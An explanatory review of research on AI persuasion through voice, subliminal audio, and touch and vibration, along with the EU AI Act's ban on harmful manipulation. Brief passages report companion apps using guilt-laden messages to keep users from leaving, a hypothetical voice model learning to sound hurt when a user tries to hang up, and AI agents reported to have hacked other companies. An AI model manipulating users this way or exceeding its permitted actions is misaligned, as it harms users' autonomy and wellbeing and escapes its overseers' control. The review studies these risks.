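Few studies directly compare an AI that talks with one that writes. Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence on persuasion sparse, and earlier marketing research produced mixed results.

In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues tested whether speech quality could explain the mixed results. They had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice or a voice that adjusted its prosody to what the user already knew. People often do this in ordinary speech by stressing the new part of a sentence. For example, a speaker might stress "waterproof" in "this camera is waterproof" if the listener already knows which camera they are discussing.

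People who heard the adapted voice had a better opinion of the brand than people who read text. Voorveld and colleagues attribute this to the voice seeming more human and personal. They conclude that synthetic speech may need to reach a certain quality before people respond to it as human-like. If so, older studies that found no advantage for voice may be weak evidence about newer voices.

The study measured attitude to a brand, which can change more easily than a political view or a decision to spend money. The advantage of speech over text also depended on prosody, so the study does not show that speech works better than text regardless of how it sounds.

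*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested AI persuaders in text and audio. Both were significantly more persuasive than control conversations on other topics. However, the audio group had only 24 people, and they could read a transcript during the conversation. The experiment shows that persuasion still works when people can both hear and read the arguments, but it can't isolate the effect of the sound.

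### Four weeks of daily conversation

A voice might also influence how attached people become to an AI system. OpenAI's emotional reliance score for GPT-Live covers only the model's replies. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured the users instead, following 981 people for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

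Participants talked to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Across the nine resulting groups, participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it. Emotional dependence covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

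At first sight, the voice groups did better than the text group. The table compares each voice group with the text group at the end of the study, adjusted for people's starting scores and the time they spent with the chatbot. Negative numbers mean the voice group did better.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
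| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences were statistically significant but small, given that the loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the dependence scale from 1 to 5. Most participants also had little room to become less dependent, since the average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45. The engaging voice had a larger advantage over text among people who were more dependent to begin with.

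Across the whole study, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and reported more problematic use. Longer daily use was associated with less socialising and more problematic use among people who used the neutral voice than among those who used text. Fang and colleagues conclude that the benefits of voice may shrink or reverse as people talk to the chatbot for longer.

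However, the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent with the chatbot. Someone going through a lonely month might talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely, in which case the chatbot would not be the cause of their loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start reduces this problem but can't remove it, because people's lives may change during the study.

Differences in usage time also complicate the comparison between voice and text. People used the text chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. The voices may therefore have influenced people partly by getting them to use the chatbot for longer. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time leaves out that influence and could make the voices look better than they were.

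The instructions for the two voices changed their words as well as their tone. An automated classifier found empathetic responses in 42.7% of the engaging voice's messages, 28.5% of the neutral voice's and 47.4% of the text chatbot's. People also made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked the neutral voice for more advice. Any benefit from the engaging voice could have come from its warm tone, its wording or the topics people discussed with it.

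Text users also revealed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, especially in public. This is evidence that a more human-sounding system does not always draw out more emotion.

The researchers randomly gave voice users either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. In an exploratory analysis, people given a voice of the opposite gender ended the study lonelier (0.17) and more dependent (0.16). These differences are larger than those between voice and text. The random assignment makes the finding worth following up, but the researchers did not design the study to test it, and they examined many other characteristics at the same time.

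Another weakness is that the study had no comparison group without an AI chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people, but Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

Later research has tried to fill that gap. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play games. It cites conflicting evidence on whether lonely and otherwise vulnerable people are more susceptible to chatbots' social effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people talked daily to an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

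That result is a reason not to treat all regular chatbot use as addiction. However, it concerns companions and games, and does not repeat the comparison of voice with text. The evidence that neutral and engaging voices have different effects over several weeks still comes mainly from the 981-person study.

### Do the words matter more than the voice?

AI can persuade people very effectively in writing, which suggests a voice may add little. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) report that AI systems beat expert human persuaders, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and earn a £1,000 bonus. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

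The humans in those contests had to type, so a canvasser who normally works face to face couldn't use voice, expression or physical presence. The result therefore doesn't show that AI text would beat the same person on a doorstep. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human's, because the two tests used different AI systems and tasks and took place about two years apart.

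More evidence that words matter comes from shopping and companion apps. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose among five books, one of which was sponsored. Between 22.4% and 61.1% chose the sponsored book, depending on how the system promoted it, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages when users tried to say goodbye. Guilt appeals and similar tactics significantly increased engagement.

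Two of the voice experiments point the same way. In the study of 616 people, changing the stance while keeping the same voice system separated the two assigned groups by 1.34 points on the 11-point scale:

0.96 + 0.38 = 1.34

In the 4,300-person phone experiment, changing the voice while keeping the same instructions made no overall difference.

But these two results don't show that words matter more in general. The first experiment compared opposite arguments, about as large a change in wording as a researcher can make, while the second compared ordinary male and female voices. A fairer test would compare a plausible range of arguments with an equally wide range of tones, using the same topic and participants. None of the main voice experiments does this, as the table shows.

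| Experiment | Words | Delivery | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Adjusted slightly | Varied | Speech |
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | Same prompt | Male or female voice | Speech |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o experiment | Varied | Varied | Speech |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Varied | Not varied | Speech |
| Voorveld and colleagues | Same product recommended | Varied | Text and speech |
| Fang and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Text and speech |

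*Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, a study of human voices, directly compares the effects of delivery and content. In an online experiment, people chose between election candidates. When the candidates were otherwise identical, voters tended to prefer the one with the lower-pitched voice. The researchers then measured how much better for a voter the higher-voiced candidate's policies had to be to offset this preference.

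Suppose a voter likes two candidates' policies equally and picks the one with the lower voice. How far the other candidate's tax policy must move towards what the voter wants before the voter switches measures the effect of pitch in units of policy. The preference for a lower voice was stronger in contests between men, but it took a larger policy difference to overcome it in contests between women. The same method could measure the effect of a synthetic voice, for example by finding how much cheaper a product has to be before shoppers choose it over a rival recommended by a warm voice.

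The effect of a voice also depends on the words it speaks. In the Mandarin study, an emotional voice made people more likely to choose a false answer in one task but less trusting of the information in another. In the phone experiment, a female-sounding voice was less influential only with certain political positions. Testing a tone with one script may therefore give the wrong answer about its effect with another.

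The evidence that words dominate is strongest for political opinions. Delivery may matter more for quick choices, such as picking one of several similar products, and for how long people keep talking. The engaging voice in the four-week study held people's attention for about 42% longer each day than text did:

6.16 ÷ 4.35 ≈ 1.42

Part of that difference may arise because speaking a sentence can take longer than reading it. The neutral voice is a better comparison, and people spent about 11% longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. Even this smaller difference could have come from the model's friendlier wording.

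## Subliminal messages: experiments and the law

Unlike the persuasive voices in the experiments above, a subliminal message is one that listeners don't consciously hear, such as a spoken instruction buried under music. Psychologists tested such messages on records and cassette tapes in the 1980s and 1990s. The European Union now bans AI systems from using subliminal messages that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

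### How researchers check that nobody noticed

The simplest way to check whether a message is subliminal is to ask people whether they heard anything. The level at which they start to say yes is called the subjective threshold. For a stricter check, a researcher might play a hidden word in half of the trials, make people guess each time whether it was there, and count the correct answers. The level below which people do no better than chance is called the objective threshold.

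The two checks can disagree. Suppose a listener says they heard nothing in any of 100 trials but guesses correctly in 60 of them. Blind guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5:

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

Someone guessing blindly would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. The listener probably picked up something, so the word was subliminal by the subjective threshold but not by the objective one. "Subliminal" effects in experiments that rely on the subjective threshold can therefore come from sounds that people partly heard. Some people also say no when they have a faint impression but aren't sure.

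The objective threshold also has a problem, because a score near 50% doesn't prove that a person perceived nothing. Someone who can detect the word slightly better than chance will often score about 50% in a short test. In *Do Subliminal Stimuli Enter the Mind Unnoticed?*, Greenwald and Draine note that critics had called the existing tests of undetectable stimuli intrinsically inconclusive, and propose a new method of analysis.

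### Speech played backwards

In the early 1980s, some preachers in North America claimed that rock songs contained satanic messages recorded backwards, and that listeners unconsciously absorbed the meaning when they played the songs forwards. Arkansas legislators passed a bill that would have put warning labels on such records.

In *Subliminal Messages*, Vokey and Read (1985) tested the claim on 65 psychology students. They recorded sentences and well-known passages, reversed them and played them without music. The students could hear the speech but its meaning was hidden, so the experiment tested whether they could understand it unconsciously.

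| Task with reversed speech | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a man's voice from a woman's | 98.9% | 50% |
| Tell whether two passages had the same male speaker | 78.5% | 50% |
| Identify English, French or German | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Tell whether a sentence had contained a given word | 55.8% | 50% |
| Tell a question from a statement | 52.1% | 50% |
| Tell whether two sentences had the same meaning | 44.8% | 50% |
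| Tell sense from nonsense | 45.2% | 50% |
| Sort statements into five types, such as Christian or satanic | 19.4% | 20% |

The students did well on questions they could answer from the sound of the voice, such as the speaker's sex, but badly on questions that depended on meaning, such as the type of sentence. They made both judgments from the same recordings, so poor recordings can't explain the difference.

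Two of the scores were significantly below chance, which is odd if the students were only guessing. One of them may be due to how Vokey and Read made the pairs with the same meaning. They put one sentence in the active voice and the other in the passive, so the two sounded different. Students who judged by sound would tend to give the wrong answer.

Another experiment tested whether reversed speech affected behaviour. Students heard sentences played backwards, such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument", and then wrote down a list of words that the experimenter read aloud. Some of the words could be spelled two ways, such as "reed" or "read". If the students had unconsciously understood the sentences, they should have chosen the rarer spelling more often, but they did not.

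Vokey and Read also found that people hear messages in reversed songs because they have been told what to listen for. The researchers listened to reversed readings of a psalm and Lewis Carroll's *Jabberwocky* until they could make out phrases, including "I saw Satan" in *Jabberwocky*. Students who were told which phrase to listen for agreed with them 84.6% of the time about which recording contained it, but students rarely found the phrases unprompted. In one check, 83.1% heard a phrase after being told about it, and 81.5% of those said they had not noticed it in five earlier playings. Anyone who asks people to search an AI system's audio for hidden speech should therefore avoid telling them what they might find.

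The Arkansas senate defeated the labelling bill after a local newspaper covered Vokey and Read's research. Many reporters had misunderstood the research, which asked whether backward messages affect people. Headlines announced that Vokey and Read had found no satanic messages in rock music, but they had never looked for any.

A later experiment supported their conclusion. In *Do backward messages unconsciously affect listeners?*, Begg, Needham and Bookbinder (1993) played statements backwards to 39 students and forwards to 33 others. In a memory test that used reversed recordings, only the students who had heard reversed speech before could tell old statements from new ones. They remembered the sounds, and Begg and colleagues concluded that the hidden meaning had no unconscious effect.

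### Self-help tapes with the wrong label

Commercial subliminal tapes promised benefits such as weight loss, a better memory or higher self-esteem. A chapter published by the National Academies describes two ways of hiding the messages. Some manufacturers masked speech with music or the sound of waves. Others speeded it up into an unintelligible whine that could contain up to 100,000 suggestions an hour, or about 28 a second:

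100,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 28

Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, gave memory and self-esteem tapes to 237 people who wanted those benefits. Some people got a memory tape labelled as a self-esteem tape, or the reverse. Neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which messages a tape contained. Mislabelling the tapes separated the effect of the hidden messages, which would improve whatever they targeted, from the effect of belief, which would make people feel an improvement in whatever the label promised.

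Participants followed the manufacturers' instructions for a month, but neither kind of tape produced its claimed effect. Memory and self-esteem scores rose regardless of what participants had listened to. The researchers called this a placebo effect, although practice at the memory tests may also have helped. More than a third of participants believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

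The trial can't rule out a very small effect. If about half of the participants had each kind of content, a simple comparison between the halves would have a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation:

1.96 × 2 ÷ √237 ≈ 0.25

Adjusting for people's starting scores could narrow the margin of error. But an effect too small to show up in such a trial would be far smaller than the advertised one.

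Other tests of the tapes also failed to find a benefit. Merikle and Skanes (1992), in *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, recruited overweight women who believed that subliminal tapes might work. One group used commercial weight-loss tapes, another used similar tapes without the messages and a third used no tapes. Weekly weighing gave no evidence that the commercial tapes worked. A committee of psychologists led by Robert Bjork had reviewed the field in 1990. According to the textbook chapter *Subliminal Perception*, it found "neither theoretical foundation nor experimental evidence" that such tapes work.

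### Hidden words that do have an effect

The best evidence for subliminal influence comes from words on a screen. In a priming experiment, researchers test whether one word affects how people respond to the next. The University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) describes a study in which participants sorted nearly 500 words as male or female names, or as pleasant or unpleasant. Just before each word, the screen flashed a hidden word between two strings of 15 consonants, which made it hard to see. The hidden word sometimes matched the next one, as when both were female names.

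*Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (Greenwald, Draine and Abrams, 1996) reported that hidden words influenced people's answers about a second word, so people can process a word's meaning without consciously seeing it. The effect appeared only if the second word followed within about 100 milliseconds. Visible words left a memory trace that the researchers could detect in the next pair of words, but hidden words left no such trace.

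An effect that brief could hardly make someone buy a product later in the day. It may also not occur with hidden speech, because a spoken word, unlike a written one, is heard over time rather than all at once.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much further the effects go. An article published by the Center for Inquiry (1999) argued that subliminal persuasion "might not be as far-fetched as some have supposed", while acknowledging the common view that hidden messages in advertisements don't change what people buy or how they vote. Priming makes such persuasion possible in principle, but an effect on how quickly people sort words is much smaller than an effect on how they vote.

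### Influence from things people do perceive

There is better evidence that something people perceive clearly can influence them without their realising it. Vokey and Read took their spelling test from an experiment by Jacoby and Witherspoon, who played such sentences forwards. Listeners became much more likely to choose the rarer spelling, even for words they did not remember hearing. The same kind of test found no effect with reversed speech.

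Jacoby and Witherspoon's listeners heard the words but later failed to recognise them. The review *Implicit Social Cognition* treats this as typical of implicit cognition, in which past experience affects what people do even though they can't report that experience. In other cases, such as the Mandarin voice study, people hear a voice clearly but show no suspicion that it is influencing them.

A testing programme has more reason to look for effects of this kind than for buried speech.

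None of these experiments used vibration, so they don't show whether a vibration too weak to feel can affect behaviour. A false heartbeat that a wearer can feel is a perceived stimulus, even if the wearer doesn't know it is false.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists prohibited practices. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), is harmful manipulation. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

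The Act does not define any of these techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticised the lack of definitions before the law was final (*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, 2023). In February 2025 the European Commission offered an interpretation in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. These guidelines are not binding (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Prohibited AI practices*).

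The prohibition applies only when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

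There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include both sound and touch. Among them are speech that is very quiet or masked by other audio, sounds too quiet for the human ear, and subtle physical sensations that people perceive only unconsciously. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, guidance from Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), defines subliminal stimuli as visual or auditory, without mentioning touch.

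The other two kinds of technique, manipulative and deceptive, can be fully audible. The Commission's example of a manipulative technique is background audio that makes users so anxious that significant harm results. Its example of a deceptive one is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative in a scam. *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, adds that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it.

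The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. For example, a voice model might learn to sound hurt whenever a user tries to end a call. The ban does not cover systems whose manipulation is incidental if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

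**Material distortion.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, but they can consider the effect on a specific person if the manipulation is highly personalised.

They can act before anyone has changed their behaviour, but they need sufficient indication that the technique is capable of causing the change. Under the guidelines, they should consider existing scientific knowledge, so the experiments on tapes and reversed speech are relevant to a legal case.

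**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant, while serious injury and self-harm do.

The Commission gives examples of subliminal techniques that would be lawful. A therapeutic chatbot could use them to help people stop smoking, because the temporary discomfort is not significant harm. A language-learning system could use them if it is open about the method and users freely consent. Researchers can also study how people respond to AI-driven subliminal stimuli in a laboratory, since the Act excludes scientific research, but this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

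### Enforcement in late 2026

The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, and the EU and national authorities began enforcing the Act's prohibitions on August 2, 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office covers systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems. The AI Office would therefore handle a complaint about ChatGPT's voice, while a national authority would normally handle one about another company's phone agent built on OpenAI's model.

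An operator that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million:

€35 million ÷ 0.07 = €500 million

The maximum fine for EU institutions is lower, at €1.5 million. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

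The EU amended the Act in 2026 with a package called the AI omnibus. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval in June. The package postpones some of the Act's other obligations. It also adds a ninth prohibited practice, which from December 2026 bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists harmful manipulation first among the prohibited practices.

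Early enforcement has dealt with other subjects. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Denmark's regulator announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The inspections included the telemarketing industry, which relies heavily on voice. But they may not have concerned manipulation of customers, because the prohibited practices also include emotion recognition at work.

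### Does the ban fit the evidence?

The tape experiments support the view that the law targets a weak effect. Participants wanted the messages to work and listened for a month, but the content made no measurable difference. Word priming is real but lasts only a fraction of a second. An authority would struggle to argue from this evidence that a whisper under background music had caused someone to lose their savings.

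The Act's requirement of actual or likely significant harm makes such a case harder still. A company might hide messages in its audio with the clear objective of distorting behaviour, but messages that have no effect are unlikely to cause such harm. The older EU ban on subliminal techniques in broadcast advertising is simpler because it does not require proof of harm.

The Commission's list of subliminal techniques also groups together techniques that work differently. A masked word is within the range of hearing and might reach the brain, but a sound too quiet for the ear to register has no obvious way to influence a listener. Another listed technique, drawing a user's attention away from something, can use sights and sounds that the user perceives clearly.

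The argument for a precautionary ban is that the experiments tested crude methods. Each manufacturer sold the same recording to everyone, whereas an AI system could vary a signal for each user, observe the response and keep what works. It could also do this with millions of people, so an effect too small to detect among 237 participants could still influence many decisions. People can't resist or complain about a signal they don't notice. Few legitimate products need such signals, so a ban would do little harm, especially with exceptions for treatment and consent.

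These arguments justify keeping the ban, but they don't show that adaptive messages work. A system can learn from users' responses only if its signals produce some response, and the tape experiments give little reason to expect one.

The evidence is much stronger for the parts of the ban that cover manipulation and deception. Audible voices have changed people's choices in experiments, and impersonating a relative can deceive someone whether or not they notice anything odd about the sound. The ban's harm condition is harder to meet, because a voice that makes shoppers pick a different product may distort their choice without seriously harming anyone. Similarly, the European Commission says that an AI companion's human-like design can be lawful if it makes users more engaged, but could be prohibited if it makes them emotionally dependent and leads to suicidal behaviour.

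## Influence through touch, vibration, heat and smell

The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include faint physical sensations, but researchers who study influence through touch have mostly used sensations that people can clearly feel. Nearly all of them have tested devices with fixed behavior, such as a phone that buzzes when a message arrives, and very few have tested an AI system that chooses how to touch someone.

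### How the devices act on the body

A typical vibration motor spins a small off-centre weight, which shakes the phone or watch around it. Force-feedback devices use motors to push or resist part of the body, and an exoskeleton can move a whole leg. The University of Chicago explains that in electrical muscle stimulation, electrodes on the skin send a small electrical impulse to the muscle underneath, which contracts whether or not the wearer wants it to.

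These devices differ in how much control they leave people. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from subtle prompts, which leave the decision to the user, to interventions so strong that the user can't resist them in the moment. A buzz on the wrist is a prompt, while muscle stimulation and exoskeletons can override a movement.

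Commercial chatbots have no haptic hardware, but a language model can write numbers and code, so a developer can connect it to any device that accepts commands from software. In *Touched by ChatGPT* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to design vibrations for a sleeve with 25 small motors on the upper arm. GPT-4o first described how an emotion or gesture would appear as pressure across the grid of motors, then wrote a program that turned its description into ten seconds of vibration. It composed the patterns in advance, so it could not respond to the wearer. A later study, *Touch Speaks, Sound Feels* (2025), combined a similar sleeve with sound.

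Other researchers train models specifically for vibration. *HapticLDM* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a written description into a vibration for games or films. The model refines the whole signal at once, whereas the earlier HapticGen produces one piece by piece. Xiong and colleagues found that their method made the vibrations more realistic and closer to the description.

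*HapticLLaMA* (2025) introduced a model for the reverse task, describing in words how a vibration feels. People rated just over 61% of its descriptions above 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. That threshold is below the scale's midpoint of 4, and a tester could not yet rely on such descriptions to check an AI system's vibrations.

The clearest example of AI that adapts touch to a person is a wearable muscle-stimulation system built by Ho, Nith and colleagues (2026) and described in *Generative Muscle Stimulation*. The system generates its own instructions for moving the user's muscles, based on the user's pose, location and view of the scene. Its purpose is to help with physical tasks, such as loading a bicycle onto a bus rack, rather than to persuade. The hardware includes an electrode suit and camera glasses, and the AI model is of the same class as GPT-4.1, according to Wearable Technologies'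 *AI-Powered Muscle-Control Suit Teaches New Skills*.

### Messages that vibrate

The best evidence that vibration can change behaviour comes from four experiments in *Good Vibrations* (Hadi and Valenzuela, 2020). In three of them, people marched in place for four minutes and tried to take as many steps as they could. A phone or smartwatch showed everyone the same encouraging texts, such as "You're doing great! Keep it up." The researchers varied only whether the device beeped, vibrated or did both when a text arrived.

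| Device | People analysed | Average steps, beep | Average steps, vibration | Average steps, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 111 | 449 | Not tested | 524 |
| Smartwatch | 86 | 256 | 371 | 332 |
| Phone (repeat) | 107 | 401 | Not tested | 457 |

In the first experiment, vibration increased the average number of steps by about 17%:

524 ÷ 449 ≈ 1.17

The estimate is imprecise. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 37 steps, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 149 extra steps:

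75 ± 1.98 × 37.4

The type of alert accounted for about 4% of the variation in steps in that experiment and 10% in the smartwatch one.

Extra attention to the texts does not seem to explain the benefit of vibration. Participants with and without vibration noticed the same number of texts, and 84 people in a separate check reported similar levels of attention and arousal. On the smartwatch, vibration alone worked at least as well as vibration with a beep, so the benefit did not depend on stimulating two senses at once.

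Hadi and Valenzuela attribute the effect to social presence, the feeling that someone is behind a message. In the repeat experiment, people rated the texting "coach" 3.03 out of 7 on this measure with vibration and 2.64 without. Vibration made the messages seem slightly less impersonal, but both averages were below the midpoint, so most people were not convinced that a person had sent them.

In the fourth experiment, held outside the laboratory, participants downloaded an app that sent nine health reminders over a day, each with a beep or a vibration. The vibration group reported an average of 41 minutes of exercise, compared with 35 in the beep group. But only 137 of the 323 people who downloaded the app finished the study, and the exercise figures depend on their memory and honesty.

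Participants could feel the vibrations, but their instructions described a test of a new coaching service and did not mention vibration. The step result appeared in all three marching experiments, though the same team ran each one. The device that vibrated also counted the steps, so an independent repeat with a separate step counter would be a stronger test. All the messages encouraged healthy effort, which most people would welcome, and the experiments did not measure spending.

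### Buying things and saying no

*Good Buzz, Bad Buzz* (2020) reports that people found phone vibrations of medium length rewarding, and that these vibrations could increase purchases in a realistic online shop. Short vibrations felt neutral and long ones felt like a punishment. A follow-up, *Pavlov's Buzz?* (Hampton and Hildebrand, 2021), examined such vibrations as conditioned rewards, signals that people have learned to associate with something pleasant.

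*Haptic-payment* tested whether vibration could reduce overspending. Paying by phone feels less unpleasant than handing over cash, and the researchers hoped that a vibration at the moment of payment would restore some of the discomfort. A gentle vibration did reduce the amount people said they were willing to spend. The effect of vibration on shoppers therefore seems to depend on how it feels and when it occurs. A company that wanted to sell more could test variations of both, as it already can with button colours.

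A vibration could also discourage a user from refusing something. In *Dark Haptics*, Tang, Venkatraj and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people, nearly all students, to complete a survey about a campus networking service that did not exist. The last three questions were whether they would recommend the service, receive its newsletter and let the project share their email address. For half the participants, answering "no" to any of these triggered a strong, alarming buzz.

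Three people switched from "no" to "yes" on the newsletter after feeling the buzz. Tang and colleagues conclude that the buzz influenced participants to give up some privacy. But their published counts leave out three others in the buzz group who never felt the buzz because they said "yes" to everything, while the control counts include everyone. The table adds these three back.

| Question | Buzz group (20 people), "yes" at first and at the end | Control group (20 people), "yes" at first and at the end |
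|---|---|---|
| Recommend the service | 18, then 18 | 17, then 17 |
| Receive the newsletter | 4, then 7 | 4, then 5 |
| Share email address | 8, then 8 | 5, then 5 |

The groups differed by two people on the newsletter, which could easily be chance. The difference of three on the email question could equally be chance or a sign that people had learned to avoid the buzz. Some said in interviews that they had thought about avoiding it.

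Participants believed they were answering a real survey, but they noticed the buzz. One compared it to an emergency alert. Some refused the next request out of defiance, and one chose "no" again to feel the vibration. Some listeners in the Mandarin voice study also resisted when a synthetic voice sounded too urgent. Tang and colleagues present their study as a first exploration, and a repeat would need many more people.

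### A slow heartbeat on the wrist

Several wrist devices imitate a heartbeat to change how the wearer feels, including the research prototypes EmotionCheck and BoostMeUp and the commercial wristband doppel. *The calming effect of a new wearable device* (Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) tested doppel on 52 people who were preparing a speech for an audience of strangers. The researchers told everyone that the wristband measured blood pressure. It vibrated about 20% slower than the wearer's resting heart rate for 25 people and switched off after ten seconds for the other 27.

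Both groups became more anxious, but anxiety rose less in the group with the vibration. On a scale from 20 to 80, their average score went from 30.2 to 38.1, while the control group's went from 33.1 to 47.0. The difference between the two increases was 6 points:

(47.0 − 33.1) − (38.1 − 30.2) = 6.0

At the end, the groups were 0.77 standard deviations apart, a fairly large gap, although about a third of it existed before the task. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress, was also 0.54 standard deviations lower in the vibration group. Heart rate did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the wearers' hearts followed the false beat.

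No participant expressed suspicion about the wristband. They could feel the vibration but did not know that it was meant to calm them, so this is the clearest evidence that a touch can influence people without their realizing it, even when they notice the touch itself.

The experiment compared a slow, heartbeat-like vibration with no vibration, so it can't show that the heartbeat pattern mattered. Any gentle vibration might have soothed or distracted people. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes doppel.

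Bartlett, Frings and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter comparison in *Evaluating Doppel's impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD*. Participants, aged 18 to 25, used either a standard doppel or one with fixed vibrations unrelated to their heart rate. They had a guide to the device, but neither they nor the researchers knew who had which version. Of the 49 people who began, 32 completed the eight-week study.

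Average anxiety fell from 56.2 to 43.1, but the two groups finished at almost the same level, 42.3 with the standard device and 43.7 with the other. The improvement could have come from vibration of any kind, from expecting the device to work or from the passage of time. This study differed from the speech experiment because its participants had ADHD, chose their own rhythms and wore the device in everyday life. It was also too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups. Still, the results don't support the idea that matching the vibration to the wearer's heart rate is what calms people.

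### Robots that touch people

Waitresses who briefly touch customers tend to get larger tips, a result psychologists call the Midas touch. Hoffmann and Krämer (2021), in *The persuasive power of robot touch*, tested whether a robot could have a similar effect. They had 48 students talk to NAO, a small humanoid robot, about their studies. During the conversation, the robot touched half of the students on the hand several times, and it asked all of them whether they would take a course in business English.

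Leaving out six students who gave unclear answers, 17 of the 21 whom the robot had touched said yes, compared with 10 of the 21 in the other group. That is 81% against 48%. Counting the unclear answers as refusals reduces both figures but leaves a similar gap:

17 ÷ 24 ≈ 71%, and 10 ÷ 24 ≈ 42%

Hoffmann and Krämer did not measure whether students who said yes to the robot went on to enrol in the course, and saying yes in a laboratory is easier than attending. They also tested whether the effect extended to other people by having the experimenter drop some papers. Thirteen of 23 students in the touch group helped, compared with 9 of 23 in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students in the touch group felt better during the conversation but did not rate the robot more highly.

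Every student in the touch group noticed the contact. Many smiled or laughed, and one briefly thought the robot had broken. Some took the touch as encouragement and others as a gesture to emphasise a point. Earlier experiments on robot touch had mixed results, and one found no effect on arousal or opinions of the robot.

Touching a robot can also influence people. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), people took more risks when a robot they had touched encouraged them to. People who trusted the robot more also took more risks, but this correlation can't show which caused the other.

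*A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 137 studies of how touch affects health, mostly through massage for adults and skin-to-skin care for newborns. In adults, touch from objects or robots improved mental health by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for touch from people. The physical benefits were similar, at 0.56 for objects or robots and 0.51 for people.

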